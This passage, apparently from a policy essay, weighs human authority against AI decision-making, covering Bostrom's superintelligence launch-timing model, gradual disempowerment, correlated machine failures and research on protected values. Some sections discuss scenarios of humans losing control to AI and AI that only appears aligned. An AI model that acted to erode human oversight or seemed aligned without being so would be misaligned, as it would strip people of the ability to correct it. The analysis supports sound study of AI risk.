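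He also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and p₀ the risk of killing everyone if the launch happened today. Safety work reduces that risk at a rate r, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The wait that gives people the most expected years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

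If the answer is negative, the best time to launch is now. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

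Waiting a few years is enough when safety improves fast, but when it improves slowly, the safety gained by waiting is often too small to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

The formula also implies that if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19 per cent, however high it started. With 8 billion people alive, launching at that risk means an expected 1.5 billion deaths.

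The 19 per cent figure depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that 1 in 40 people die each year. That constant rate fits an average of 40 remaining years, but it implies 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With the real death rate of about 0.8 per cent a year, the same formula gives a launch threshold of about 6 per cent risk. In the case that starts at 20 per cent, the wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years. The 97 per cent limit stays the same, because it depends only on the average years people have left.

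Other assumptions can reverse the answer. With a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch now. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before it, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is again best to launch now. If people also care less about extra years the more they already have, it is best to wait more than four years.

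In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to test. He therefore suggests getting to that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before putting the system into full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a pause could backfire, for example if work moved to less cooperative countries or into military programmes, or if a short pause became a permanent ban. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

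Bostrom's argument doesn't support giving up human authority. His plan requires somebody to read the test results and hold the system back if they are bad, and he says that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on it. His model also counts any launch that cures ageing as a success, whether or not people remain in charge afterwards. It does, however, estimate what people would lose by never building superintelligence rather than surrendering control. On his assumptions, and with a low risk of disaster, the average person would lose more than a thousand expected years of life.

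### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company or government that launched superintelligence would be making that decision for 8 billion people.

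In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can analyse a choice without deciding who ought to make it. That is fair, but who decides matters because, by his own results, old and sick people gain most from an early launch, and young and healthy people from a later one. The date therefore can't be settled by considering a single person's interests.

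Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained in the same discussion that the model leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait longer, but concern for parents is a reason to hurry. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he would not endorse that view all things considered. Häggström finds this defence too convenient, because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis and leave the one that includes future generations for later.

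A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that the model has no outcome worse than death. If the people who control a superintelligence used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, living for 1,400 years would be worse than death. This objection matters to the question of human authority because the model assumes that a longer life is good whoever is in charge.

Another commenter suggested that freezing people for later revival would offer them a similar chance without endangering everyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in freezing, or better still in longevity medicine, would justify waiting longer, but he thinks few people would choose to be frozen.

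### Many small transfers

Kulveit also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (with Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument that transferring decisions to AI can be harmful even when each transfer is an improvement. The paper describes how people could lose their influence through many small transfers, without any machine seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice help, but this dependence may matter more. A state needs taxpayers, which gives it a reason to educate them, and it needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI did most of the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would resemble an oil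 state.

A city could replace its bus drivers with safer machines, a ministry could replace its tax inspectors with more accurate ones, and an army could replace its guards in the same way. Each change might save lives or money, but together they would remove drivers who could strike, inspectors who could leak an unlawful order, and guards who could refuse one. Planners would miss these losses if each compared only human and machine error rates for one kind of decision.

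Competition makes the process hard to stop, since a company or country that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that does not. Attempts to repair the damage can also make it worse. For instance, if a government supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages would disappear but expects people to keep their property. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of danger, and would be few enough to cooperate. On this view, a small number of people would probably hold nearly all the power. The paper guesses that, if AI does what its makers intend, a future in which everyone loses power is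 about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Most people would find little comfort in this. Someone who owns no shares and whose vote no longer matters has lost her authority, whether machines or billionaires hold it. Wealth may not protect the owners forever either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

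According to the same critique, it could be a "grave mistake" not to hand over control to AI that is truly aligned with human interests, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and such an AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. If so, insisting on human decision-makers would be like letting a ten-year-old make the important decisions. But this argument requires some way to tell a truly aligned AI from one that only seems aligned, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

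Critics also expect people to fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and changes of direction, as happened with earlier technologies. The American bills to keep human drivers in taxis and trucks support his view, because they show people resisting at a very early stage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond. But people resist by striking, voting and protesting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to weaken. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, before anyone can be sure it is necessary.

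### How small a risk would cancel the savings?

One can weigh the lives saved against the danger by calculating what risk of catastrophe would cancel them out. Suppose driverless cars save 30,000 lives a year for 20 years, or 600,000 in total. The yearly figure is roughly what the United States would save if machines did all its driving with 80 per cent fewer deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, a 0.0075 per cent chance of human extinction, or about 1 in 13,000, equals 600,000 expected deaths. If handing over the driving raised the risk of extinction by more than that, it would kill more people on average than it saved.

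The same arithmetic can favour speed. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths on average as a 0.75 per cent chance of losing everyone. Someone should therefore wait a year for safety research if they think it would cut that risk from 10 per cent to 9, but not if they think it would cut it from 2 per cent to 1.8.

The probabilities in these sums are guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50 per cent. Other people think the danger is negligible. With a break-even point of 0.0075 per cent, almost anyone can choose a believable guess that supports the conclusion they already hold.

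The figure of 60 million is also a maximum. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If a year's delay led to 6 million deaths, the break-even risk would be 0.075 per cent.

Deciding how much of the total risk to attribute to each transfer is even harder. Suppose that 100 transfers would save 600,000 lives each, or 60 million in all, but would together create a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 400 million lives, far more than the transfers would save. Yet a planner who assumes that a single transfer does not affect the total risk would conclude that each one is well worth making.

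If the risk were divided equally, each of the 100 transfers would carry a 0.05 per cent risk, or 4 million expected deaths, and people would reject them all, which could also be a mistake. If nearly all the danger came from five transfers, such as those that put machines in charge of soldiers, police and lawmaking, people could refuse those five and still save 57 million lives by accepting the other 95. Driverless taxis probably belong among the 95, since replacing taxi drivers doesn't stop residents from voting out their city council.

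The sums also don't distinguish between losses that people can recover from and losses that they can't. A government that delays AI for a year can change its mind the next year, though this doesn't help those who died in the meantime. After extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody can correct the mistake. And because the sums count only deaths, they leave out the harm of a future in which everyone survives under rulers they can never remove.

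Including future generations changes the result more than anything else. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If so, a delay that caused 60 million deaths would be justified if it reduced the risk by 0.6 millionths of a percentage point. That is less than a millionth of the 0.75 per cent needed when only people now alive count.

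*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against giving the risk of extinction extraordinary weight, and for judging AI by the standards people use for other policies. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of superintelligence against the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. He was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, but called any such estimate very speculative.

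### When every machine makes the same mistake

The calculation of avoidable harm uses average error rates, which do not show whether errors happen separately or all at once. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, and the doctors at each have a 1 per cent chance a year of failing to recognise some new infection. About 10 hospitals miss it each year. The other 990 can take those hospitals' patients, and their correct diagnoses help to expose the error.

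Now suppose that all 1,000 hospitals use the same program, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing to recognise the infection. The average is still 10 failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no hospital fails, and in the remaining year they all do, so there is nowhere to send the patients and no correct diagnosis to compare with the wrong ones. If 1,000 failures at once do more than 1,000 times as much harm as one, the program is worse than the doctors even though its average error rate is the same.

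Human errors are not fully independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and in the Dutch benefits scandal, officials and judges applied the same harsh interpretation of the law for years. When machines share a software fault, a single update can fix it in all of them. The risk of machines failing together is therefore a reason to demand a lower error rate from them, especially where a simultaneous failure would be disastrous, but it does not rule out using them.

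Using programs from several companies should help, because different companies' models tend to make different mistakes. But the models can still pick up bad behaviour from a common source. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and later models were trained on their accounts. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but a hospital that bought a second program as a backup might find that it shared a more dangerous fault with the first.

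### Can people give up the cases and keep the rules?

A possible compromise is to let machines decide individual cases while people write the rules, audit the results and keep the power to take decisions back. Legislatures already work much like this when they write the law on disability benefits without deciding anyone's claim. The compromise would keep most of the savings in lives and avoid the errors that people often add when they have to approve every case.

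People can take decisions back from software only if someone is still able to make them. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists when it lets software read every scan. It trains no new ones, and 4 per cent of those remaining leave each year. After ten years, it has about 665. If its hospitals need at least 600 to manage without the software, the country can no longer switch it off from the thirteenth year, even though the law still allows it. The remaining radiologists may also be badly out of practice.

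Kulveit and colleagues expect skills to decline even before machines take over, because people and employers will stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon replace. They also doubt that humans will remain in control of audits. Oversight boards may remain without being able to control the AI systems that carry out policy, and reviewing one complex system may require another. Politicians might still pass laws but ask AI what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is.

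The better a machine performs, the harder it becomes to take decisions back from it, because the argument for giving it those decisions also counts against ever reversing that choice. If driverless cars were saving 30,000 American lives a year, switching them all off for a month to investigate a possible fault would lead to about 2,500 more deaths. An official who did this and found nothing wrong would face the same accusation Andreessen makes against people who slow AI down.

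There are ways to keep human authority usable. Radiologists could read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's answers, which would keep them in practice and test the software at the same time. This would add to salary costs but would not cause deaths. Keeping human drivers in practice on real roads would. If people did a tenth of the driving, about 3,000 of the 30,000 people saved each year would die. Simulators or a second company's software would be better backups for driving.

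Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but think they will mostly serve as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade such a rule when following it means losing larger benefits, and a country that keeps the rule alone may fall behind others. They also suggest measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also recommends AI representatives, which could help people keep up with machine decisions but would make them depend on AI for their political influence too.

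The compromise is most likely to last where people can judge the results and have an alternative. Anyone can count road deaths, and a city that lost confidence in its driverless taxis could buy different ones or go back to hiring drivers. Unjust sentences and bad laws are much harder to count. If machines also drafted the laws and staffed the police, people who wanted to take those decisions back would need the machines' cooperation.

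## Do people abandon protected values when shown the cost?

People who say they would never let a machine make some decision have rarely had to say how many deaths would change their minds. Psychologists have asked similar questions about forests, fish, kidneys and disputed land. In most of these experiments, some people gave up their absolute refusal when they considered a particular case, but more kept it.

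Seven small experiments by Baron and Leshner had more mixed results than their description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" suggests. The idea that people give up such values easily comes largely from these experiments.

### Asking people for counterexamples

Baron and Leshner suspected that people say "never" because they haven't tried to think of exceptions. Someone may agree that no benefit could justify destroying a rainforest, but not have considered a cure for malaria. An older survey they cite found that 89 per cent of Americans believed in free speech for everyone, whatever their views, but only 29 per cent would let groups like the Nazis speak on public television. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because free speech need not include airtime, so Baron and Leshner had people supply their own counterexamples.

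In the first experiment, Leshner interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 actions. They answered "never acceptable" 57 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 28 per cent for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins to 90 per cent for a company dumping its trash in a river. Leshner then asked them to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable. They could think of such benefits for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but changed only about 10 per cent of their "never" answers.

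The second experiment gives little support to the idea that the students thought their counterexamples too far-fetched to count. Its 50 participants could say that they could imagine a sufficient benefit but that such situations do not happen in the real world, and they chose this answer only 7 per cent of the time. They said 38 per cent of the time that they could imagine no acceptable case.

The third experiment shows why the 10 per cent figure needs a comparison group. Participants dropped their "never" in 40 per cent of the cases where they found a counterexample, and in 5 per cent of those where they found none. Yet the overall share of protected answers fell only from 57 to 54 per cent, because people also switched to "never" on actions they had first called acceptable. A drop that small could easily be chance. Some of the students in Philadelphia may likewise have changed their answers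 just because they were answering a second time.

In the fourth experiment, twenty-nine people looked for counterexamples to four of eight actions, and the other four served as a comparison. Protected answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent for the challenged actions and went from 46 to 47 per cent for the rest. This is the best evidence that the challenge works, and also that its effect does not spread to other actions. People did not look for exceptions unless someone asked them to. If people think about human authority in the same way, someone persuaded by crash data to accept driverless cars may still say that machines should never replace judges.

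Baron and Leshner also sorted the written replies. In 51 cases, the person had first said "never". Respondents changed their answer in 17 of these cases and could think of no sufficient benefit in 18. In the other 16, they wrote down a benefit that would justify the action and then repeated that no benefit could.

Most of the benefits people named were more of the same thing that was sacrificed, such as saving several species by sacrificing one. Only nine of the 33 were of a different kind, such as saving human lives by sacrificing a species. Opponents of human-decision rules ask for this less common kind of exchange, because they want people to give up authority to save lives. An example of the more common kind would be letting software act alone against hackers who are about to seize control of a power grid, so that people keep control of the grid.

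*Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, a later article by Poliquin in an undergraduate journal, tested concrete cases on an older group of 76 adults, whose average age was 43. One case asked whether it was acceptable to eliminate 100 factory jobs to stop pollution that would wipe out four species. People gave up about 10 per cent of their protected answers, much as in Philadelphia. The figure was 17 per cent when they said yes or no to a proposed exchange, but 3 per cent when they had to say how much would be enough and could reply that no amount was. Poliquin suspects that the option to reply "no amount" reminded them of their values.

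None of these experiments had more than 76 participants, and most of Baron and Leshner's were students. Each experiment took a single session, so nobody knows whether the people who abandoned a protected value still held their new view a week later. Baron and Leshner add that someone who stops saying "never" may still demand a very large benefit.

### Making the harm small or unlikely

If a value is worth infinitely more than anything else, even a tiny risk to it should be unacceptable. Baron and Leshner tested this by asking 49 people to imagine they were officials deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries, for example, but it might also kill one in a million people who ate it, or drive wild plants to extinction.

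In some of these cases, people said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then. Baron and Leshner counted these answers as protected values. But the same people approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. Their approval fell to 28 per cent when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000, and to less than 8 per cent when it was 1 in 10. Where people had no protected value, approval fell from 86 per cent at the lowest risk to 34 per cent at the highest.

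Baron and Leshner acknowledge that people may treat a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero. Their last experiment therefore also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values were as sensitive to the amount as people without them. This is evidence against Baron and Spranca's theory, which implies that the amount should matter little.

By analogy, someone who would never surrender human authority in general might accept driverless taxis because one fleet hardly threatens that authority. But Baron and Leshner point out that small risks add up when a policy repeats them. If a government makes 1,000 decisions that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out a species, the chance of losing at least one species is 63 per cent. People could approve each of the small transfers of authority that worry Kulveit and colleagues without agreeing to the combined risk.

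### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Baron and Spranca's theory also predicts that people with protected values will show more omission bias, because they object more to causing harm than to letting it happen. Allowing machines to make decisions is an act, while keeping the rule that humans must make them looks like doing nothing.

Baron and Leshner measured the bias with questions like this one: An epidemic will kill 1,000 children unless the government starts a vaccination programme, but the vaccine will kill some children. What is the largest number of vaccine deaths at which you would start the programme? Someone who only counted deaths would say 999. Across eight such problems, the groups' average answers ranged from 36 to 52 per cent of the harm that acting would prevent.

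A limit of 45 per cent means counting harm caused by acting about 2.2 times as heavily as harm from doing nothing, and Waymo's cars would easily meet that limit on injuries. But 45 per cent is an average. Some people would not accept a single death, and those with more protected values tended to set lower limits. Limits rose by only 2.5 percentage points when people thought of counterexamples, and fell by 2.2 points when they were not asked to.

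The bias also depends on how the researcher asks. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found none in 2003, when they asked about vaccination at several fixed levels of risk instead of asking for the highest risk people would accept. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin compared the two methods using 74 students. In one problem, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill some species downstream. Half the students named the largest loss they would accept. The others said yes or no to losing 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

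Students with a protected value for fish accepted smaller losses than other students when they had to name a limit, but larger losses when they answered yes or no. Bartels and Medin suggest that asking for a limit makes people wonder whether they should act at all, while a list of numbers implies that some exchange is appropriate and draws attention to the net benefit. They compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who may be reluctant to sell it at any price but, once she decides to sell, may insist on the best price out of the same respect for it.

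On this view, when people with protected values consider consequences, they care about them more than other people do. Baron explains some of the answers differently. A student who says yes to every number up to 18 may just prefer to act, whatever the numbers are.

Comparing the options side by side has an even stronger effect. In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2008) had 48 students judge officials who faced problems like the epidemic. One official started a vaccination programme that killed 480 children and saved 600. Another refused to kill any children, and the 600 died. When students judged one official at a time, they rated officials who acted at 4.3 out of 8 if the problem involved one of the students' protected values, and 5.4 if it did not.

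About two months later, 32 of the same students judged both officials together, and now clearly preferred the one who acted, whether or not they had a protected value. Students with a protected value were, if anything, harsher on the official who let everyone die. Slotkin's essay makes a similar comparison between the driverless car and the human driver. News reports of driverless car crashes show only one side of that comparison, usually in detail.

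The details of the case also affect people's answers. In another of Bartels's experiments, 71 students said whether they would harm one person to save a group, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). Their average answer was 0.45 in the standard version. It fell to 0.37 when the harm was described more vividly, and rose to 0.54 when harming one person would save about 20 people instead of about six.

In these problems, however, some fish die to save other fish and some children die to save other children, so nobody has to give up one value for another. Someone who objects to machine judges may not care at all about saving a larger number of human judges somewhere else.

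### Anger at the exchange itself

Tetlock and colleagues studied exchanges between different values by asking politically active students about buying and selling such things as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. What counts as sacred therefore depends on the community. Libertarians who accept the sale of kidneys may not treat having a human taxi driver as a sacred value either.

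Considering the exchanges also made some people more committed to their values. The researchers asked the students to volunteer against a fictitious ballot measure to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives who had just judged the list of exchanges rated their willingness at about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for those who had not yet seen it. They may have felt tainted by considering the exchanges, or the list may have convinced them that the threat was real. A campaign that asks voters how many lives human control is worth could therefore lead some of them to volunteer against it.

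Readers of the story about a hospital director expressed more outrage if he thought for a long time (3.4 out of 7) than if he decided quickly (1.5), even when he chose to save the boy. An official who orders a careful study of how much money human judges are worth may therefore anger people even if she keeps every judge.

Tetlock found that anger is much less of an obstacle when people see the exchange as routine or tragic. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) helps to explain this. In the study, 84 Zurich students faced choices such as whether a village should spend its money on flood protection or on a facelift for its square. The students found this taboo trade-off easy and not very upsetting, and nearly all of them strongly favoured flood protection, with an average answer of 1.3 on a scale from 1 (clearly for protection) to 7 (clearly for the square).

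Responses to a tragic version of the flood problem, with a sacred value on each side, averaged 3.7, close to the midpoint of 4. Students rated the difficulty of tragic choices at 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.3 for taboo ones. People can decide by applying a rule, without further thought, when only one option is sacred, but not when both are.

Describing a choice as tragic doesn't tell people which value to give up. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine they were President and had to cut government programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When two protected values conflicted, people put one first in 53 per cent of cases and preferred to cut a little from both in 35 per cent. They mostly did not think it immoral to sacrifice one. But in 23 per cent of cases they said such choices can always be avoided, about twice as often as when neither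 value was protected.

This kind of compromise resembles giving a human the final say, which keeps some human authority and some of the machine's accuracy. People who defend human-decision rules by pointing to speed cameras or extra staff also hope to avoid the choice, and they may be right where somebody will pay for those measures.

### Paying for kidneys

Organ sales are a closer parallel to human authority because there a moral rule conflicts with saving lives. Paying for a kidney is illegal almost everywhere. In 2018 about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and several thousand a year died because they could not find a donor.

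Tetlock (2000), in *Coping With Trade-Offs*, examined how people reason about such exchanges. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on his findings, 90 per cent of the people he surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption. They said the rich would get the organs and babies, the poor would sell out of desperation, and there might be other ways to solve the problem. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor received vouchers to buy organs, that everyone had a generous minimum income, and that every other method had failed. Sixty per cent still opposed the markets.

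If both figures are shares of everyone surveyed, a third of the opponents had meant their objections literally and dropped their opposition when Tetlock asked them to imagine safeguards that met those objections. The other two-thirds either had reasons they had not mentioned or did not believe the safeguards would work. A person can reasonably doubt a promise that a machine judge will be fair, accurate and open to appeal without holding a protected value.

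*Paying for Kidneys?* (Elías, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) provides the best evidence on whether saving more lives changes people's minds. In its survey, 2,666 Americans each considered one system for paying kidney donors and said whether they would prefer it to the present law at five levels of benefit. Support rose from 57 per cent if payment produced no extra transplants to about 70 per cent if it produced enough for every patient.

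Most of the people in those averages fell into three groups. About 46 per cent supported payment at every level of benefit, 21 per cent opposed it at every level, and 18 per cent opposed it at first but switched when the number of extra transplants was high enough. So roughly two in five of the initial opponents changed their minds, and about half stayed opposed even when payment would have ended the shortage.

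The experiment may overstate how easily people switch. Like Connolly and Reb's method, it took each person through a series of rising benefits, which suggests to them that the benefit ought to matter. But the people who never switched seem to have been sincere. The researchers gave everyone a chance to have money donated to a foundation that wants to allow more payment of donors. Only 21 per cent of the firm opponents agreed, compared with 43 per cent of the others, although refusing also meant forgoing some money themselves.

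Support depended more on who paid the donor than on how much the donor received. It was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did, because people thought it unfair that some patients could afford a kidney and others could not. Raising the payment from $30,000 to $100,000 had no effect on support. The same economists, Elias, Lacetera and Macis, had found this pattern in an earlier experiment. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* reports that the median respondent would accept payment by a public agency if it raised the kidney supply by 6 percentage points, but would accept private payment only for a rise of 30 points.

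That is fairly little to accept in exchange for something the law treats as not open to trade. It also suggests that much of the opposition to selling organs is about fairness, which a government can address. Opposition to machine decisions may also be partly about fairness. For example, a patient who objects to diagnosis by software might object less if rich and poor patients got the same software.

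### When an offer makes people angrier

In some political conflicts, offering people more to give up a value makes them more opposed, which suggests they aren't defending it only to get a better offer. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments in which Israeli settlers and Palestinians judged imaginary peace deals. Each deal required their side to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who did hold it sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Anger fell when the other side instead made a symbolic concession by giving up something sacred of its own.

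Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports similar results from Indonesia and from a study of Iran's nuclear programme. In the Iranian study, some participants read about a deal in which the United States would reduce its aid to Israel, and others read about the same deal with $40 billion for Iran added. Participants who considered the nuclear programme sacred expected less support and more anger among Iranians when the deal included the money. These were predictions of how other people would feel, which are weaker evidence than the participants' own reactions.

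These results are hard to reconcile with "weakly held", but the settings were very different. Baron and Leshner's students had no stake in the forests, and the offer did not come from an enemy. An Israeli settler who is offered money for land may take the offer as an insult from the other side, and would have to face the neighbours after accepting it. Human authority over taxis or X-rays currently seems closer to the forests. It could become more like the land if a political movement formed around it, and some of the language at the Boston hearing on driverless cars already sounds like that of such a movement.

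It is less obvious what a symbolic concession would be when the other party is a technology company. The company might, for example, accept a legal duty to let a city shut down its machines at any time. The company would lose little by this if the machines worked well, and it would be acknowledging that people are in charge.

### Do sacred values survive high stakes?

Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, note that most research on sacred values used low-stakets settings. They argue that people must defer less to these values as the stakes rise, because nobody can spend without limit on every sacred cause. Governments then have to put hidden prices on things they call priceless, which makes those values only pseudo-sacred. For example, a highway agency that refuses to spend $50 million on a barrier expected to save one life has valued that life at less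 than $50 million, even if its officials call life priceless.

This is an argument from scarcity, not an experimental result. It works best where keeping the value costs a government money it could spend on something else. Disability examiners are an example, since Congress sees the bill for them every year. A law that reserves diagnosis for doctors can harm patients without any such bill, because a patient whose cancer a doctor missed may never learn that software would have found it. Such a law could cause many deaths and still create little pressure to change it.

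Politicians also have a reason not to acknowledge trade-offs. In another of Tetlock's studies, described in *Tetlock and Taboo*, students judged politicians who gave different kinds of arguments about abortion. The more a politician acknowledged that the issue involved a difficult trade-off, the less people on the politician's own side trusted them. The other side gave them almost no credit for it, and only people who were deeply torn approved. A leader who believes that insisting on human control sacrifices lives or welfare may therefore deny this in public. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* adds that the attraction to moral absolutes is strong, and perhaps essential to social cohesion.

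### Lives or savings in exchange for human authority

These experiments suggest that people will easily refuse a machine that only saves money, because that trade-off looks taboo. If a machine saves lives, they can see the choice as tragic, which makes them think harder, and they may then accept or refuse the machine.

Most real proposals would both save money and help people. Letting an insurer's software refuse treatment mainly saves money, so California's law against this fits the taboo pattern, and few voters are likely to feel torn about it. Software that finds tumours saves lives, but it may also let a hospital employ fewer radiologists. Faster disability decisions save the government money and spare applicants a long wait that a few of them would not survive. Supporters will emphasise the benefits to patients and opponents will emphasise the profits, and both descriptions can be accurate.

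The tragic description also has to be believable. It fails if the lives saved are hypothetical, or if a speed camera would save them just as well. Defenders of human authority can use it too, by arguing that machines nobody can overrule will eventually cause deaths or loss of freedom. People then have to weigh some lives against others and judge how likely each loss is.

Adding a financial benefit to a good argument may even weaken it. If patients hold human judgment sacred in the way that some Iranians hold their nuclear programme sacred, a hospital would do better to promise only fewer deaths than to promise lower costs as well, although an economist would consider the second offer better.

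## Does opposition to AI decision-makers fade when AI is shown to save lives?

People's attitudes to forests, kidneys and disputed land are only a rough guide to how they will treat AI. Researchers have now asked similar questions about AI itself, and they distinguish opposition that fades once AI does the job better (performance-based) from opposition that remains however well AI performs (principle-based). Most of the opposition in these studies looks performance-based, but a minority of people say that no benefit would change their minds. Americans also object far more to AI judges than to AI clerks.

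### Jobs that people would give to a better machine

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations for a 2025 working paper, "Performance or Principle". According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining an AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with today's AI and 58 per cent with the better one.

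These percentages count occupations, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. If opinion was almost evenly divided on many jobs, a small shift could have moved a lot of those jobs from opposition to support.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 12 per cent of occupations stayed off limits for this reason. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post on the paper, gives the four highest scores as 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, and 5.62 for "administrative law judges, adjudicators, and hearing officers". File clerks score 2.17.

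Administrative law judges hear disability appeals, the stage where a faster decision-maker could save the most time, so the argument that slow offices justify using AI will probably meet the most resistance there. The size of the stakes doesn't seem to explain the scores, since transportation planners score only 2.38 even though their decisions about roads can affect how many people die.

The survey produced 23,570 ratings, ten per participant, so only about 25 people rated each occupation. With so few raters, the order of the top four occupations could be due to chance, but the gap between judges and file clerks is much too large to be.

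For 42 per cent of occupations, the public did not support automation even with better and cheaper AI. People found automating 12 per cent repugnant, which leaves about 30 per cent that they neither supported automating nor ruled out on principle. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs that people did not support automating even if the machine was better. Participants may have doubted that AI could really run a reactor more safely, or they may have wanted bakers to keep their wages, and neither is an objection to machine authority as such.

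The survey also described the improved AI as both better and cheaper, so nobody can tell how much each contributed or whether the savings put some people off. Participants were not told that anyone's life was at stake, which might have made them more willing to accept a machine doctor.

Support was much higher for AI that assists a worker instead of replacing one, at 94 per cent with current AI and nearly 96 per cent with the improved version. This was the survey's closest measure of support for giving a human the final say. The preference is a problem for anyone who wants the most accurate decisions, because people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

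### Choosing between two drones

Weapons are a harder test, since even some people who welcome driverless cars want autonomous weapons banned. In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (*Algorithmic Aversion?*, 2023) gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with one of two drones. A human pilot would choose targets for one by remote control, and a computer program would choose them for the other. Participants said which drone the commander should use.

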